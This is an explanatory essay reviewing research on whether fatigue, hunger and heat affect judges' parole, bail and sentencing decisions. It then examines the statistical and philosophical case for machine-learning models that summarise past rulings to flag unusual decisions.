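Two of the original researchers later studied the same setting again. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) analysed 804 rulings on new parole requests from 2005, 2006 and 2008. It kept the cases at the end of each session, avoiding the trimming that Glöckner had criticised.

The share of prisoners released fell from about 60% to around 30% over a session. The decline was much smaller with the facts of the case held constant. Each later place in the session then reduced the chance of parole by about 1.4 percentage points, so a prisoner heard sixth instead of first would lose about seven points.

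Meier and colleagues also tested the rival explanations. Prisoners heard later in a session were less likely to have lawyers, as Weinshall-Margel and Shapard had said, but the decline persisted both among prisoners with lawyers and among those without. Eleven other characteristics showed no trend over the session. The researchers also tested several predictions of Glöckner's theory and found little sign that the decline occurred mainly because judges were aiming for a certain session length.

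There are still reasons for doubt, because two accounts of the same parole boards differ on how the order of cases was set. According to the 2011 paper, lawyers' arrival times determined it. Meier and colleagues report officials as saying that the prison service set it at random, though traffic sometimes upset the plan. Both accounts make deliberate sorting less likely.

A second reason comes from the paper's main finding, that prisoners heard later in a session were more likely to return to prison by 2013. Meier and colleagues conclude that parole itself prevents reoffending, and that prisoners who missed out on it because of a late hearing did worse as a result. Their central estimate is that parole lowers such a prisoner's chance of returning by 64 percentage points, yet only about half of the prisoners who served their full term returned at all. The margin of error is wide enough to include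 much smaller effects, and the prisoners whose outcome depended on timing may have been at unusually high risk. But the same pattern would also appear if some of the late prisoners had been riskier from the start, in ways that the judges noticed but the files did not record.

There was therefore probably some decline in these hearings, and tiredness may partly explain it. Tiredness is a much less plausible explanation for the fall to zero.

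### Bail hearings, traffic courts and asylum claims

If deciding many cases in a row makes judges favor the status quo, the effect should also appear in other courts. The effects measured there are mostly small, and some go in the opposite direction.

The most informative evidence on bail comes from arraignments in a large urban court system in the United States. At these first hearings, judges decided whether to release defendants before trial. Release rates fell modestly in the hours before lunch and before dinner, even after adjustment for the facts of the cases. But they did not recover after the meal, and the "hungry judge" effect is named for that recovery. Judges were also no more likely to agree to the prosecutor's bail request at one hour than at another, although agreeing would have been an easy choice for a tired judge.

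A smaller bail study, *Tired Judges*, covered 284 hearings before two judges in two New Jersey jurisdictions. It measured fatigue by the order of the cases and the length of the session. It linked fatigue to the bail amounts both judges set, but only one judge engaged less with cases as fatigue increased. Two judges are too few to support a general conclusion.

Unlike most US courts, those in Pulaski County, Arkansas, keep a public record of when each case came up. Hemrajani and Hobert (2024), in *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior*, used it to study every traffic case there in 2019 and 2020. They found signs of fatigue at arraignments, where judges were less likely to dismiss charges in cases that came up later, which fits the idea that tired judges leave things as they are. Traffic cases are very different from parole decisions, though, and a judge who hears dozens of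 minor cases may rely on habit more than one who is deciding whether to release a prisoner.

US immigration judges, who decide whether to let people stay as refugees, show a different daily pattern. They have granted asylum more often just before lunch and towards the end of the day. Meier and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Plonsky and others, which found that asylum judges were less likely to grant the day's earlier claims. Meier and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the caseload, since those judges decided at most five cases a day. That may be right, but a theory of fatigue is hard to test if it predicts harsher decisions in one court and allows more lenient ones in another.

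Asylum rulings also vary with the previous decision. Judges who had just granted asylum were one to two percentage points less likely to grant the next claim, in courts where the average grant rate was about 35%. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) attributed this to the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a coin that has just landed heads is due to land tails. A judge who has granted one claim may likewise feel that a refusal is due, even though the cases are unrelated. By contrast, the Israeli parole judges were more likely to grant a request if they had been generous so far that day. Perhaps similar cases came in clusters there, or perhaps the judges were more lenient on some days than others, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

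### Lost sleep and fasting

When the clocks go forward in spring, people lose about forty minutes of sleep. The Association for Psychological Science's *Switching to Daylight Saving Time May Lead to Harsher Legal Sentences* describes research finding that judges in the United States gave longer sentences the day after the change than on other days. The clock change is a natural experiment because it tires everyone on a date that no judge or lawyer picked.

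The legal scholar Holger Spamann reanalysed the federal sentencing data and found no significant effect between 1992 and 2003, the period in which the original researchers had found one. He traced their result to how they had transformed the sentence lengths and selected cases. From 2004 to 2016, sentences on the Monday after the change were shorter on average.

Evidence from Ramadan counts against any simple rule that hungry judges are harsher. Mehmood, Seror and Chen (2023) studied roughly half a million criminal cases from Pakistan and India and found that Muslim judges acquitted more defendants when the daily fast was longer. The fast runs from dawn to sunset, so its length varies by place and with the season in which Ramadan falls. Ramadan is also a month of prayer and charity, so the study cannot isolate the effect of hunger.

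### Heat outside the courtroom

A striking result about outdoor temperature was disputed and did not hold up. In 2019, Anthony Heyes and Soodeh Saberian reported that US immigration judges granted asylum less often on warmer days, even though they worked in air-conditioned buildings. They estimated that the grant rate fell by about 1.1 percentage points for each extra 10°F.

Spamann found several errors in the data. The original analysis had treated withdrawn and abandoned claims, 27% of the total, as if a judge had rejected them. It had averaged the weather over the working day in Greenwich time instead of local time, and had given a court in Arlington, Virginia, the readings for Arlington, Texas. It had also used the date the court closed each case, which could be well after the hearing. When Spamann made these and other changes and extended the sample from 2000–2004 to 1990–2019, the estimate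 changed sign, and judges were, if anything, very slightly more generous on warm days.

Heyes and Saberian accepted many of the corrections but found an effect of heat again for the original years by leaving out Chinese applicants. They argued that a special law made those cases different. Roodman (2025), in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*, rejected this defence. As he reads it, judges had less freedom in Chinese cases, so heat could affect their decisions less. But judges disagreed about Chinese applicants as widely as about other applicants, with one never granting them asylum and another granting it 90% of the time.

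Heyes and Saberian found that California's parole board released fewer prisoners on hot days in 2012–2015. Their corrected estimate was a grant rate 3.6 percentage points lower for each additional 10°F. Roodman applied the same method to hearings from 2016 to 2019 and got 0.4 points, which is well within the range of chance. Spamann found no clear effect of temperature on whether federal judges imposed prison in about 472,000 sentencing decisions.

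Roodman concluded that the only workable explanation for the whole set of results was publication bias or some similar filter, which makes studies that find an effect more likely to be published than studies that don't. Researchers have looked for links between rulings and football results, birthdays, initials and much else. If they test twenty factors that have no effect, and each test has a one-in-twenty chance of a false positive, then on average one factor will appear to affect rulings.

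Whether heat affects judges' decisions is not quite settled. Roodman lists a study from New South Wales that found essentially no effect, one from Texas that found fewer dismissals and longer sentences on days above 90°F, and one from India that found more convictions in hotter weather. He did not re-examine them.

### The hungry judge as an argument for AI

By October 2021, Google Scholar listed 1,415 citations of the Israeli study. Chatziathanasiou, a legal scholar, found that writers on AI and law were especially fond of it. When critics worry that an algorithm may be biased, a common reply is that human judges are biased too, and the hungry judge is the standard example.

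Chatziathanasiou objects that the example distorts the comparison between judges and risk models. If parole really depended on when the judge last ate, almost any consistent procedure would be an improvement, and a legislature might adopt a risk model without looking closely at its flaws. The model may disadvantage certain groups, its maker may keep its workings secret, and judges may rely on it too much. He argues that if Israel had handed parole decisions to an algorithm because of the 2011 study, it would have taken on these risks without fixing a real problem. He calls this "problem gerrymandering", which means defining a problem so that a favoured solution fits it.

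He also worries about public trust, which courts depend on for their independence. Far-right politicians in Germany have already used the study to demand harsher sentences and a "diet" of reduced funding for judges.

Chatziathanasiou goes further and concludes that, on the evidence he reviews, there is no hungry-judge effect. That conclusion is too strong, because the newer parole data show a decline that the known objections do not fully explain. His advice about using the effect to argue for algorithms still holds, though. A possible drop of a few percentage points over a session is a much weaker reason to bring in an algorithm than a fall from 65% to zero, and it would be misleading to cite the larger fall as a measure of how hunger affects judges.

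Most of the case for machine-learning advice does not depend on time-of-day effects. There is better evidence for differences between judges who read the same file or receive cases at random, and these differences are often far larger than any effect in the later studies of fatigue or heat. A small average effect also does not prove that individual judges are consistent. If one judge becomes harsher when tired and another becomes more lenient, the two changes will cancel out in the court's figures. Studies of time of day and temperature can detect only within-judge variation that pushes most judges in the same direction. The remaining variation could be large or small, and an argument for advice should not assume that it is large.

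Advice from a model also might not help a tired judge. A model that ignores the time of day will give the same output at nine and at noon, but the judge reading it will still be tired. If depletion does lead judges to take the easiest option, that option may be to accept the model's score late in the morning.

A parole board worried about late hearings could try simpler measures first. Meier and colleagues suggest compulsory breaks. The board could also randomize the order of the day's cases and decide in advance which ones it will hear before each break. This would stop weaker cases from collecting at the end of a session and judges from postponing long ones until after lunch. If grant rates still fell as the session went on, the board would have much better evidence that the judges were the cause.

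## How does a model summarise past sentencing and parole decisions?

A judge who wants to know how her colleagues would decide a case can search the court's records. In *Statistical Precedent*, Copus (2020) imagines an American appeal judge doing this for a civil case. She looks up cases in which the plaintiff had no lawyer and finds that her court reversed the lower court's ruling in 16% of them. When she adds the other facts of her case, no case matches. Dropping two of those facts gives her six cases, with four reversals. Dropping one more gives her 231 cases, with 21 reversals, which lowers her estimate of the reversal rate from 67% to 9%.

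A decision model automates this search and looks for the best compromise between the narrow answer and the broad one. Some researchers hope its prediction will be more reliable than the individual rulings it is based on, an idea that began in fields other than law.

### A formula that beats the expert it copies

*Judgmental bootstrapping* means fitting a formula to an expert's past judgements and then using the formula in place of the expert. *Machines Finding Injustice* (Laqueur and Copus, 2020) traces the idea to early twentieth-century work on judging corn. According to Armstrong's *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2001), researchers in several fields took up the idea in the 1960s, unaware of one another's work until the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed it in 1971.

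In *A Case Study of Graduate Admissions* (1971), Dawes studied a university committee that chose graduate students. He found that a weighted sum of the facts the committee considered could simulate its judgements. The sum also predicted the students' success, measured by faculty ratings, better than the committee did.

A formula that copies a committee's ratings of applicants can predict later success better than the ratings themselves. Each rating consists of a part that the formula reproduces and a remainder. Suppose the ratings have a correlation of 0.30 with later success (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and 0.75 with the formula's output. If the remainder is unrelated to success, the formula's output has a correlation of 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40 with success.

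The calculation depends on that "if". In the notation from Cole's case, the remainder contains both noise (ε) and the relevant facts that only the human sees (U). If a committee learned something true in an interview, replacing the committee with the formula discards that knowledge, and the formula may then do worse than the committee.

Another explanation, which Dawes suggested in 1972, is that almost any weighted sum may beat human judges, provided each fact counts in the right direction. If so, the formula draws little on the committee's expertise beyond the knowledge that good grades are a good sign.

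Dawes could see how the students turned out, but no later event will show that thirty months was the right term for Cole. In sentencing, researchers can therefore test only how well a model predicts rulings. Some models do this well. In a contest that Copus describes, a statistical model using six general facts about each case correctly predicted 75% of US Supreme Court outcomes, compared with 59.1% for legal specialists.

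### From case files to a predicted grant rate

Laqueur and Copus call their machine-learning version of bootstrapping *synthetic crowdsourcing*. To build such a model for a parole board, an analyst first collects past rulings and usually has to discard many of them. In their bail study of Houston, Manchanda and colleagues began with 531,921 cases and kept 22,361. They removed duplicates, releases without a hearing, people already held by another authority, and records with missing facts, among others. A model built this way describes only the kinds of cases that the analyst kept.

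Next, someone has to turn each file into variables. California's parole hearings produce almost no structured data, so Hong needed software to work through about five million pages of transcripts. Someone also has to decide how to code each ruling. The Israeli parole judges often postponed requests, and a model that counts postponements as refusals will predict something different from one that leaves postponements out.

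The analyst then removes the variables that should not affect the outcome. Laqueur and Copus list the judge's identity, the preceding rulings, the time of day, the weather, the judge's mood and whether her football team won the night before. If chance decides which prisoner gets a harsh judge or a late hearing, a prediction made without these variables averages over their effects.

If cases are not assigned to commissioners at random, removing the commissioner's identity from the data may not remove the commissioner's influence. Suppose one harsh commissioner hears most of the cases at one prison. A model given the prison but not the commissioner will still predict fewer grants there, and her severity will look like a fact about the prisoners. It is also debatable whether some variables should be kept, such as whether the prisoner has a lawyer. Where unrepresented prisoners do worse, as they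 did in Israel, keeping that variable lowers their predicted grant rate, but dropping it may remove information about the strength of the case if lawyers tend to take stronger ones.

Fitting the model raises the same problem the appeal judge faced. Copus points out that ten yes-or-no facts produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of case, so a court with 10,000 past rulings has only about ten of each. An estimate from ten cases can vary widely by chance, but using a much broader group may bring in cases that are too different to be relevant. Statisticians call this the trade-off between variance and bias.

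A model can count a fact in part. In a simple version, the broad group gets the weight of, say, twenty cases. The appeal judge's six close matches had four reversals, and the broad group had a rate of 9%, so the combined estimate is

(4 + 20 × 0.09) / (6 + 20) ≈ 22%.

The choice of twenty is a guess. Machine learning replaces it with trial and error. The program fits many candidate models to one part of the data, tests each on another part, and keeps the one that predicts best. The analyst should then test that model on cases the program has not used, preferably later ones, since the court will use the model on future cases.

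Copus trained a model to predict reversals in civil appeals in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western United States. He used 16,357 rulings from 1996 to 2010 for training and 1,890 from 2011 and 2012 for testing. The predictions had good *calibration*, meaning that they matched the actual rates. When the predicted chance of reversal rose by one percentage point, the reversal rate rose by about 1.06 points. The model's *AUC* was about 0.70, meaning that it had about a 70% chance of ranking a randomly chosen reversal above a randomly chosen affirmance, compared with 50% for guessing.

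Even a perfect model of an inconsistent court cannot reach an AUC of 1. Laqueur and Copus describe three types of case that judges grant 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. If a court had equal numbers of each, a model that predicted those rates exactly would have an AUC of only about 0.86, because judges would grant some of the 10% cases and deny some of the 90% cases.

A decision model has better data than a risk model in one respect. Researchers can observe reoffending only among people whom a court or board released, which is known as the *selective labels* problem. Every case that reaches a decision has a ruling, so a decision model can learn from refusals as well as grants.

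### The imaginary vote

Laqueur and Copus ask the reader to imagine every judge voting on every case many times, in the morning and the afternoon, after her team has won and after it has lost. No court could do this, so the model estimates the result. A predicted grant rate of 90% for a case is supposed to mean that about 90% of the votes on it would favour release.

Laqueur and Copus use a theorem by the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet to explain why the vote deserves respect. Suppose a question has a right answer and each voter finds it with probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and this advantage grows with the number of voters. With p = 0.6, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of eleven, and about 98% in a group of 101. With p = 0.4, larger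 groups do worse, and the majority in a group of 101 is right only about 2% of the time. They note that p doesn't have to be above one half for every voter, as long as the average is.

Parole decisions fit these conditions loosely. Commissioners who read the same psychologist's report are not independent. If all 101 followed a report that was right 60% of the time, their majority would also be right 60% of the time. Checking that p is above one half also requires some way of identifying the right answer.

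Laqueur and Copus avoid the last difficulty by defining an error as a decision that most judges would consider wrong. But this makes the majority right by definition, so Condorcet's theorem adds nothing. The theorem supports their approach only if there is a right answer independent of the vote and some reason to think that judges usually find it. Their other arguments don't need the theorem. They say that counting judges equally avoids a dispute over whose judgement is best, and Copus adds that reducing inconsistency has value even if the court's shared view is flawed.

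The imaginary vote also differs from a real one because no second judge has seen the prisoner. The model uses rulings in other cases that look similar on paper. Copus concedes in a footnote that good calibration cannot show what explains a prediction. If a hundred prisoners each have a predicted grant rate of 40% and the board releases forty, the commissioners might be split 40 to 60 on every case, or they might all agree on which forty to release because of something said at the hearing that is not in the data. The model gives the same output whether the commissioners are badly inconsistent or unanimous.

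### Lifers in California

California's parole board was an early subject for this method. Copus's dissertation, *Machine Learning and the Reliability of Adjudication*, uses the board's hearings to demonstrate synthetic crowdsourcing. The board's records are unusually open because hearing transcripts are public, although the commissioners deliberate in private. Laqueur and Venancio's *A Computational Analysis of California Parole Suitability Hearings* analyses the transcripts of every hearing from 2011 to 2014, more than 8,000. The stakes were high, as more than 35,000 people, over a quarter of the state's prisoners, were serving life sentences with the possibility of parole at the time of that analysis.

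A model's predictors come from what the board has in front of it: the offence, a psychologist's risk score, the prison record and letters of support. A hearing lasts two or three hours. The board's executive officer described its purpose as finding out "Who were you then? Who are you today, and what's the difference?" Who the prisoner was at the time is far easier to code as data than how they have changed since.

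*Machines Finding Injustice* describes the method but gives no accuracy figure for California, so it does not show how closely a model matches that board's decisions. Other analyses of the transcripts show some of the patterns such a model would learn. Hong measured the influence of the presiding commissioner, which averaging across commissioners could reduce. *Racial Disparities in Lifer Parole Outcomes* (2021), which covers more than 700 hearings, found that Black candidates were less likely than white candidates to receive parole. Averaging would not remove such a disparity if most commissioners contributed to it.

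A later project aims to use the transcripts much as Laqueur and Copus propose. According to the University of Oregon's *UO law prof on quest to root out injustices in parole decisions*, the project's software looks for more than fifty facts in each transcript, including the crime, the risk assessment and the number of rehabilitation programmes. The researchers want to find unusual decisions that might deserve a second review. They had to sue the state for data on race, which is needed to check whether a model treats Black and white prisoners alike.

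### Choosing which decisions to review

Laqueur and Copus do not want the judge to see the prediction before she rules. They would use it afterwards, to decide which rulings a higher court or panel should look at first. Their measure is the *degree of error*:

degree of error = |ruling − predicted grant rate|

Each ruling counts as 1 for a grant and 0 for a refusal. Here are five invented parole decisions in the order a reviewer would read them.

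| Prisoner | Predicted grant rate | Ruling | Degree of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 0.88 | Refused (0) | 0.88 |
| Baker | 0.15 | Granted (1) | 0.85 |
| Cruz | 0.55 | Refused (0) | 0.55 |
| Diaz | 0.70 | Granted (1) | 0.30 |
| Evans | 0.05 | Refused (0) | 0.05 |

The model estimates that 88% of the imaginary votes would have been to release Adams, so his refusal goes to the top of the list. The reviewer may find that he threatened a witness last month, which the data did not include, and let the refusal stand. The votes in Cruz's case are close to evenly split, so neither another refusal nor a grant would be surprising. Copus thinks a court should use cases like Cruz's to clarify the law, since its judges evidently disagree about what the law requires. Evans comes last because almost everyone would refuse him, so the list will never bring his case forward even if they are wrong about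 prisoners like him.

The formula treats surprising grants and surprising refusals alike, so it works poorly for a board that seldom grants parole. Suppose its predicted grant rates run from 5% to 60%. A refusal can then score at most 0.60, while a grant can score up to 0.95. The top of the list will fill with people the board released, even though the tool is meant to find prisoners who were treated unjustly. The board could avoid this by ranking grants and refusals separately.

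The same lopsidedness complicates Copus's evidence from the Ninth Circuit. He reasoned that if the degree of error measures disagreement, judges should dissent more often from rulings that score high. They did so in 29% of published rulings with a degree of error above 70%, compared with about 17% of all published rulings in his data (83 of 498). But in the first version of his model, the predicted reversal rates ran from 7% to 61%, so a decision to affirm could not score above 61%. If the final version had a similar range, nearly all the rulings above 70% were reversals, and judges may have other reasons to dissent from reversals. High-scoring rulings also later fared worse on further appeal and in how other courts discussed them. The score therefore seems to measure something real, though most of the rulings it marked as outliers had no dissent.

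### A range of sentences

Laqueur and Copus suggest that this approach is better suited to sentence length than to parole, because a number of months carries more information than a yes or no. A grant of parole does not show whether the board was certain or nearly refused.

A model of sentence length should report more than one number. Suppose that in 400 similar cases half the judges gave six months and half gave thirty. The average is eighteen months, which no judge chose. A predicted distribution would show both clusters. One way to produce it is to weight each past case by its similarity to the new one, then sort the sentences from shortest to longest. Since many offenders do not go to prison, the model also needs to predict the chance of a prison term before its length.

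In the 400 invented cases like Cole's, the median minimum term was fourteen months. Suppose the rest of the distribution looked like this:

| Percentile | Minimum term |
|---|---|
| 5th | 4 months |
| 25th | 9 months |
| 50th | 14 months |
| 75th | 20 months |
| 95th | 30 months |

Cole's judge, who chose thirty months, would learn that about 380 of the 400 offenders received shorter terms. That may surprise her, because judges rarely see one another's files and she may have thought thirty months was ordinary. The comparison gives her a reason to ask what makes Cole's burglary worse than the other 380 burglaries.

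A sentence at the 95th percentile is not necessarily wrong. About one sentence in twenty will lie above that percentile in any court, even one that never makes a mistake, because some burglaries are worse than the records show. A percentile also doesn't measure how far a sentence is from the median. Cole's term is sixteen months above the median, but for an offence on which judges agreed closely, a term two months above the median might also be at the 95th percentile.

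A percentile near the top of a distribution also depends on few cases. Only about twenty of the 400 sentences are longer than Cole's. Chance could easily have made that eleven or twenty-nine, which would put him between about the 93rd percentile and the 97th. With only twenty similar cases, a single sentence would be longer than his. A program that shows the judge a percentile should therefore also show the number of cases it is based on.

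### Missing facts, shared habits and new laws

Bond decisions in Houston show how a model can misrepresent past decisions when its data leave out a relevant fact. Some magistrates there seemed to favour release on a personal bond for people whom the immigration authorities wanted to hold. Manchanda and colleagues learned from the paperwork that these magistrates often expected the immigration authorities to deal with the person. A model trained only on the bond decisions could treat an immigration hold as evidence that magistrates considered someone safe to release.

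Models fitted to one magistrate mispredicted about 6% of that magistrate's decisions, but far more when the researchers applied them to two colleagues. A single model for the whole courthouse would average conflicting rules, so its predictions might not match any magistrate's practice.

Averaging past decisions can correct only the errors on which judges differ. If half the judges are too harsh on burglars and half too lenient, their mistakes may cancel. If all but one are too harsh, the average is too harsh as well, and the model will flag the one who gets it right. Copus is most concerned about cases that judges habitually skim. Suppose 75% of panels would reverse a certain ruling after careful reading, but one in five of those panels affirms it through inattention. The records will then show a reversal rate of 60%, and such cases will move down the list of those needing attention, so judges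 will keep skimming them.

He proposes several remedies. A court could rank neglected types of case only against one another, give a random sample of cases a full review whatever their scores, or ask outside lawyers and professors to decide some cases carefully and add their answers to the data. The last two could reveal carelessness that doesn't show in a court's own records, but would do less about a prejudice that the outside lawyers share.

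A change in the law can suddenly make a good model inaccurate. A model trained on English rulings from 2020 to 2025, for example, would still predict immediate prison for many offenders who now benefit from the presumption in favour of suspending short sentences. Copus suggests giving recent years more weight and choosing a new model every year through a public competition to predict the next year's rulings. But just after a reform, the analyst must choose between a few rulings under the new law and many outdated ones.

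Judges can also change the records by responding to the model. Laqueur and Copus argue that their proposal largely avoids this, because judges would make the first decision without seeing a prediction and the data would reflect their changing views. This argument is only partly convincing, since Copus also expects judges to move towards the court's usual practice if they know their decisions may be reviewed. The effect would be stronger if judges saw the prediction before sentencing. In *AI-assisted Penal Sentencing*, Andrei Poama of Leiden University calls one objection to showing them the prediction first "epistemic free-riding".

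If every judge in Cole's court moved her sentences halfway towards the median, the 95th percentile would fall from thirty months to twenty-two. The next model, trained on those sentences, would show much closer agreement among the judges, even if none of them had changed her mind about what sentence a burglary deserves.

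## Is the usual decision a reason to decide the same way?

Suppose Cole's judge has thirty months in mind, and before she passes sentence she sees the prediction, a median of fourteen months in 400 similar cases. She now knows that her colleagues usually gave shorter sentences in such cases, but it is less clear what she can conclude from this about Cole.

The usual sentence could give the judge two reasons to follow it. The first is equal treatment. If burglars like Cole normally get fourteen months, a thirty-month sentence treats him worse than them, even if nobody can prove that fourteen is right. The usual sentence may also be evidence, since a judge who finds that nearly all her colleagues chose a shorter sentence may suspect that she has misjudged the case. Some objections to decision models weaken only one of these reasons.

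### What comparable offenders received

In *Predicting Proportionality* (2018), the legal scholar Vincent Chiao argues for an algorithm that predicts what sentence a judge in the same jurisdiction would regard as proportionate. According to Ryberg's *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the judge may depart from the prediction and must still give her own reasons, and her sentence is added to the data for later predictions. Chiao thinks the scheme is attractive even if nobody is sure what punishment is for, because the program works from judges' sentences and needs no theory of punishment of its own.

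The proposal is persuasive largely because proportionality is partly relative. Nobody can work out from the facts of a burglary alone that it deserves fourteen months, but most people agree that equally serious crimes should bring equally severe penalties. If they are right, the sentences comparable offenders receive help determine what is proportionate for Cole, and a good prediction of the typical sentence is evidence of the right one.

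Ryberg objects that relative proportionality is not enough, because it would allow 25 years for a minor theft as long as every worse crime got a longer sentence. If a court had given one petty thief twenty years, few people would want the next one to get twenty as well. Many philosophers who base punishment on desert think that present sentences are much too long. Andreas von Hirsch, one of the most influential, held that even the most serious crimes should seldom get more than five years. If they are right, a decision model leads judges to converge on sentences that are much too long.

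Whether pulling judges toward the usual sentence is an improvement depends on what the right sentence is. Suppose three judges would give 8, 16 and 24 months for the same burglary, and advice pulls them to 12, 16 and 20. If the right sentence is 10 months, the average distance from it falls from about 7.3 months to 6. If the right sentence is 4 months, the average distance stays at 12, because the severe judge's sentence moves four months closer to it while the lenient judge's moves four months further away.

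*Questioning Blackmun's Thesis*, a 2015 simulation study of sentencing guidelines, shows the more hopeful result on a larger scale. In one example, guidelines make the average sentence two years too long but cut the standard deviation, a measure of spread, from six years to four. The average distance from the ideal sentence then falls from 5 years to about 3.5. The study assumes that judges were right on average before the guidelines, which von Hirsch would deny.

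Ryberg's objection therefore shows that greater uniformity may bring no benefit, not that it does harm overall. Even this conclusion assumes that every excess month counts equally. If the tenth excess month is worse than the first, bringing the longest sentences closer to the average helps even when all the sentences are too long. Ryberg knows of nobody who has defended this view, but many people would rather see two prisoners each held a year too long than one held two years too long.

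Chiao wants to compare algorithms with the courts we have, not with a perfect system. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a chapter written in reply, objects that nobody can call a change an improvement without knowing the ideal. This objection is slightly too strong, since in the burglary example it is enough to know that the right sentence lies between the lenient judge's and the severe judge's. Training a model on ideal sentences instead of real ones would avoid the problem, but Ryberg doubts that this is workable. Judges would have to decide many past cases again, and the results might conflict with the penalties the legislature has set.

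### A man called Giovanni

All this assumes that a judge can learn from the model what her colleagues would do in the case before her. Bex and Prakken (2021) deny this in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*. They discuss yes-or-no predictions, so parole illustrates their point better than sentencing. Suppose a model predicted "grant" in 200 test cases and the board granted parole in 160 of them. The model now predicts "grant" for a new prisoner, Ford. On their view, it doesn't follow that a reasonable commissioner would have an 80% chance of releasing him.

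Their companion paper, *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, explains the mistake with the example of a man called Giovanni. Suppose 80% of people with an Italian first name are Italian. If we know only his first name, we can reasonably put the chance that he is Italian at 80%. If we then learn that his surname is Dutch, the 80% no longer applies to him, because it describes people about whom we know only the first name.

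Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*. Every person belongs to many groups with different rates, and one group's rate does not settle the probability for a member we know more about. A commissioner who has read Ford's file has far more information than the model's prediction of "grant".

In an invented set of 100 predictions, 70 cases are clear and the model gets them all right. The other 30 are hard, and it gets ten of them right. Its overall success rate is 80%, but no single case has an 80% chance of a correct prediction. The commissioner has to study Ford's case to find out whether it is clear or hard, and Bex and Prakken conclude that she can then ignore the prediction.

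Their argument shows that the commissioner should not adopt the 80% as it stands, but not that the prediction is worthless. Giovanni de Vries is still more likely to be Italian than Jan de Vries, so the first name remains evidence after we learn the surname. Similarly, the commissioner may learn from a prediction how her colleagues have reacted to facts she can see for herself. But she has no rule for combining the prediction with everything else she knows.

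Bex and Prakken also consider a model that gives a separate probability for each case, and reply that it may be confidently wrong. This is less likely if the model is well calibrated, as Copus's model of civil appeals was, but even a well-calibrated probability reflects only the facts in the data. Chiao's proposal has the same limit, and he accepts that judges would have to watch for rare facts that make a normally reliable prediction unreliable. For example, if a gang had threatened Cole's sister to make him commit the burglary, the median of 400 ordinary burglaries would be little help in sentencing him.

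According to Bex and Prakken, an explanation in legal terms could help a judge. Models that predict from the date of the case or the name of the lower court cannot provide one. Nor can models that find patterns in the wording of judgments, because nobody can tell whether those patterns reflect legal grounds. A model built on legally relevant facts might show that boards usually refuse parole to prisoners with recent violent misconduct. The commissioner should then weigh that reason for refusal as she would weigh one in a law journal, and disregard the fact that it came from a successful model.

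This last step goes too far if she cares about equal treatment, because then what other prisoners received matters in itself. But she still needs the explanation to check that the model compared Ford with the right people. Bex and Prakken point out that a model working from text can miss a small difference in wording that matters a great deal in law.

### Fewer errors or individual justice

Suppose research showed that judges who always followed the model's predictions made fewer mistakes on average than judges who studied every detail. Bex and Prakken concede that they would then see no principled reason against relying on the model if the aim is to make as few errors as possible in the long run. If the aim is justice in the individual case, they consider the prediction irrelevant. They compare the court to a bank, which wants to limit its losses over thousands of loans and need not consider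 what makes one customer unusual, even though the customer wants it to.

The two aims are closer than the comparison suggests. A bank can do well while turning away many people who would have repaid, but a court's errors are injustices to individual people, so a court that makes fewer errors treats fewer people unjustly. Suppose commissioners who study every detail get 120 of 1,000 cases wrong, while the model gets 90 wrong, including 50 that the commissioners also get wrong. Following the model would spare 70 people an error and impose one on 40 others. A prisoner who does not know which group he would be in has good reason to prefer the model, because it cuts his risk of a wrong decision from 12% to 9%.

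Anyone who still prefers the commissioners must therefore mean something by "individual justice" besides getting individual cases right. Perhaps each prisoner has a claim to have someone consider his circumstances. The 40 could then fairly complain that a commissioner would have noticed what the model missed. But that claim is about how the board decides, and the board has to weigh it against the 70 people who would otherwise suffer an error.

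Chiao's later paper, *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law* (2023), examines the intuition behind such complaints, which is that showing something is true of many people like you is different from showing that it is true of you. In a standard example, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nothing distinguishes the innocent one. Many philosophers would refuse to convict any of them on that evidence alone, although each is 99% likely to be guilty.

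Chiao replies that judges generalise too. A judge at a bail hearing who considers the defendant's unemployment, drug use and demeanour is relying on beliefs about other people, usually untested ones. Insisting on individual proof can also hurt defendants. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a condemned man offered statistics suggesting that Georgia was far more likely to impose the death penalty on people whose victims were white. The US Supreme Court rejected his claim because he could not show that any official had discriminated against him personally.

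Bex and Prakken have therefore conceded more in principle than they acknowledge. The concession does little for decision models in practice, because someone first has to count the errors, and no test settles whether a prison sentence was right. Bex and Prakken contrast this with skin cancer, where a laboratory can examine the cells and determine whether the doctor or the program was correct.

The concession also applies only to judges who *always* follow the model. A judge who treats the prediction as one consideration among many might follow it in the wrong cases and lose the benefit.

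### Judges who copy the average

Even if the usual decision is good evidence now, it may become worse evidence as judges rely on it. Poama starts from Condorcet's theorem about the reliability of independent majorities. A judge who believes that a prediction reflects such a majority has good reason to prefer it to her own opinion. Her colleagues can reason the same way, but judges who do so free-ride on other people's independent judgements without adding their own.

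List and Pettit (2003), in *An Epistemic Free-Riding Problem?*, show how quickly this can stop the theorem from applying. Suppose the 101 voters from the earlier example, each right 60% of the time, are commissioners who vote in turn on whether a prisoner is fit for release. Each can see the votes before hers, assumes they were independent, and wants her own vote to be correct.

The first two commissioners vote as they think. If they agree, the third is more likely to be right if she joins them, even if she privately disagrees. If they split, she breaks the tie and the fourth joins the majority. Everyone after that copies the majority. This copying lowers the group's reliability from about 98% to about 65%, which is the reliability of a majority of three. On List and Pettit's measure, an independent vote adds log(p / (1 − p)) to the support for a conclusion, where p is the voter's chance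 of being right, and a copied vote adds nothing, so a result of 101 to 0 could rest on only two independent opinions.

Poama's *SAILS Lunch Time Seminar* (2024) distinguishes free-riding from automation bias and describes free-riding as rationally harder to address. Automation bias is a mistake that training might correct, but a free-riding judge has an argument for what she does.

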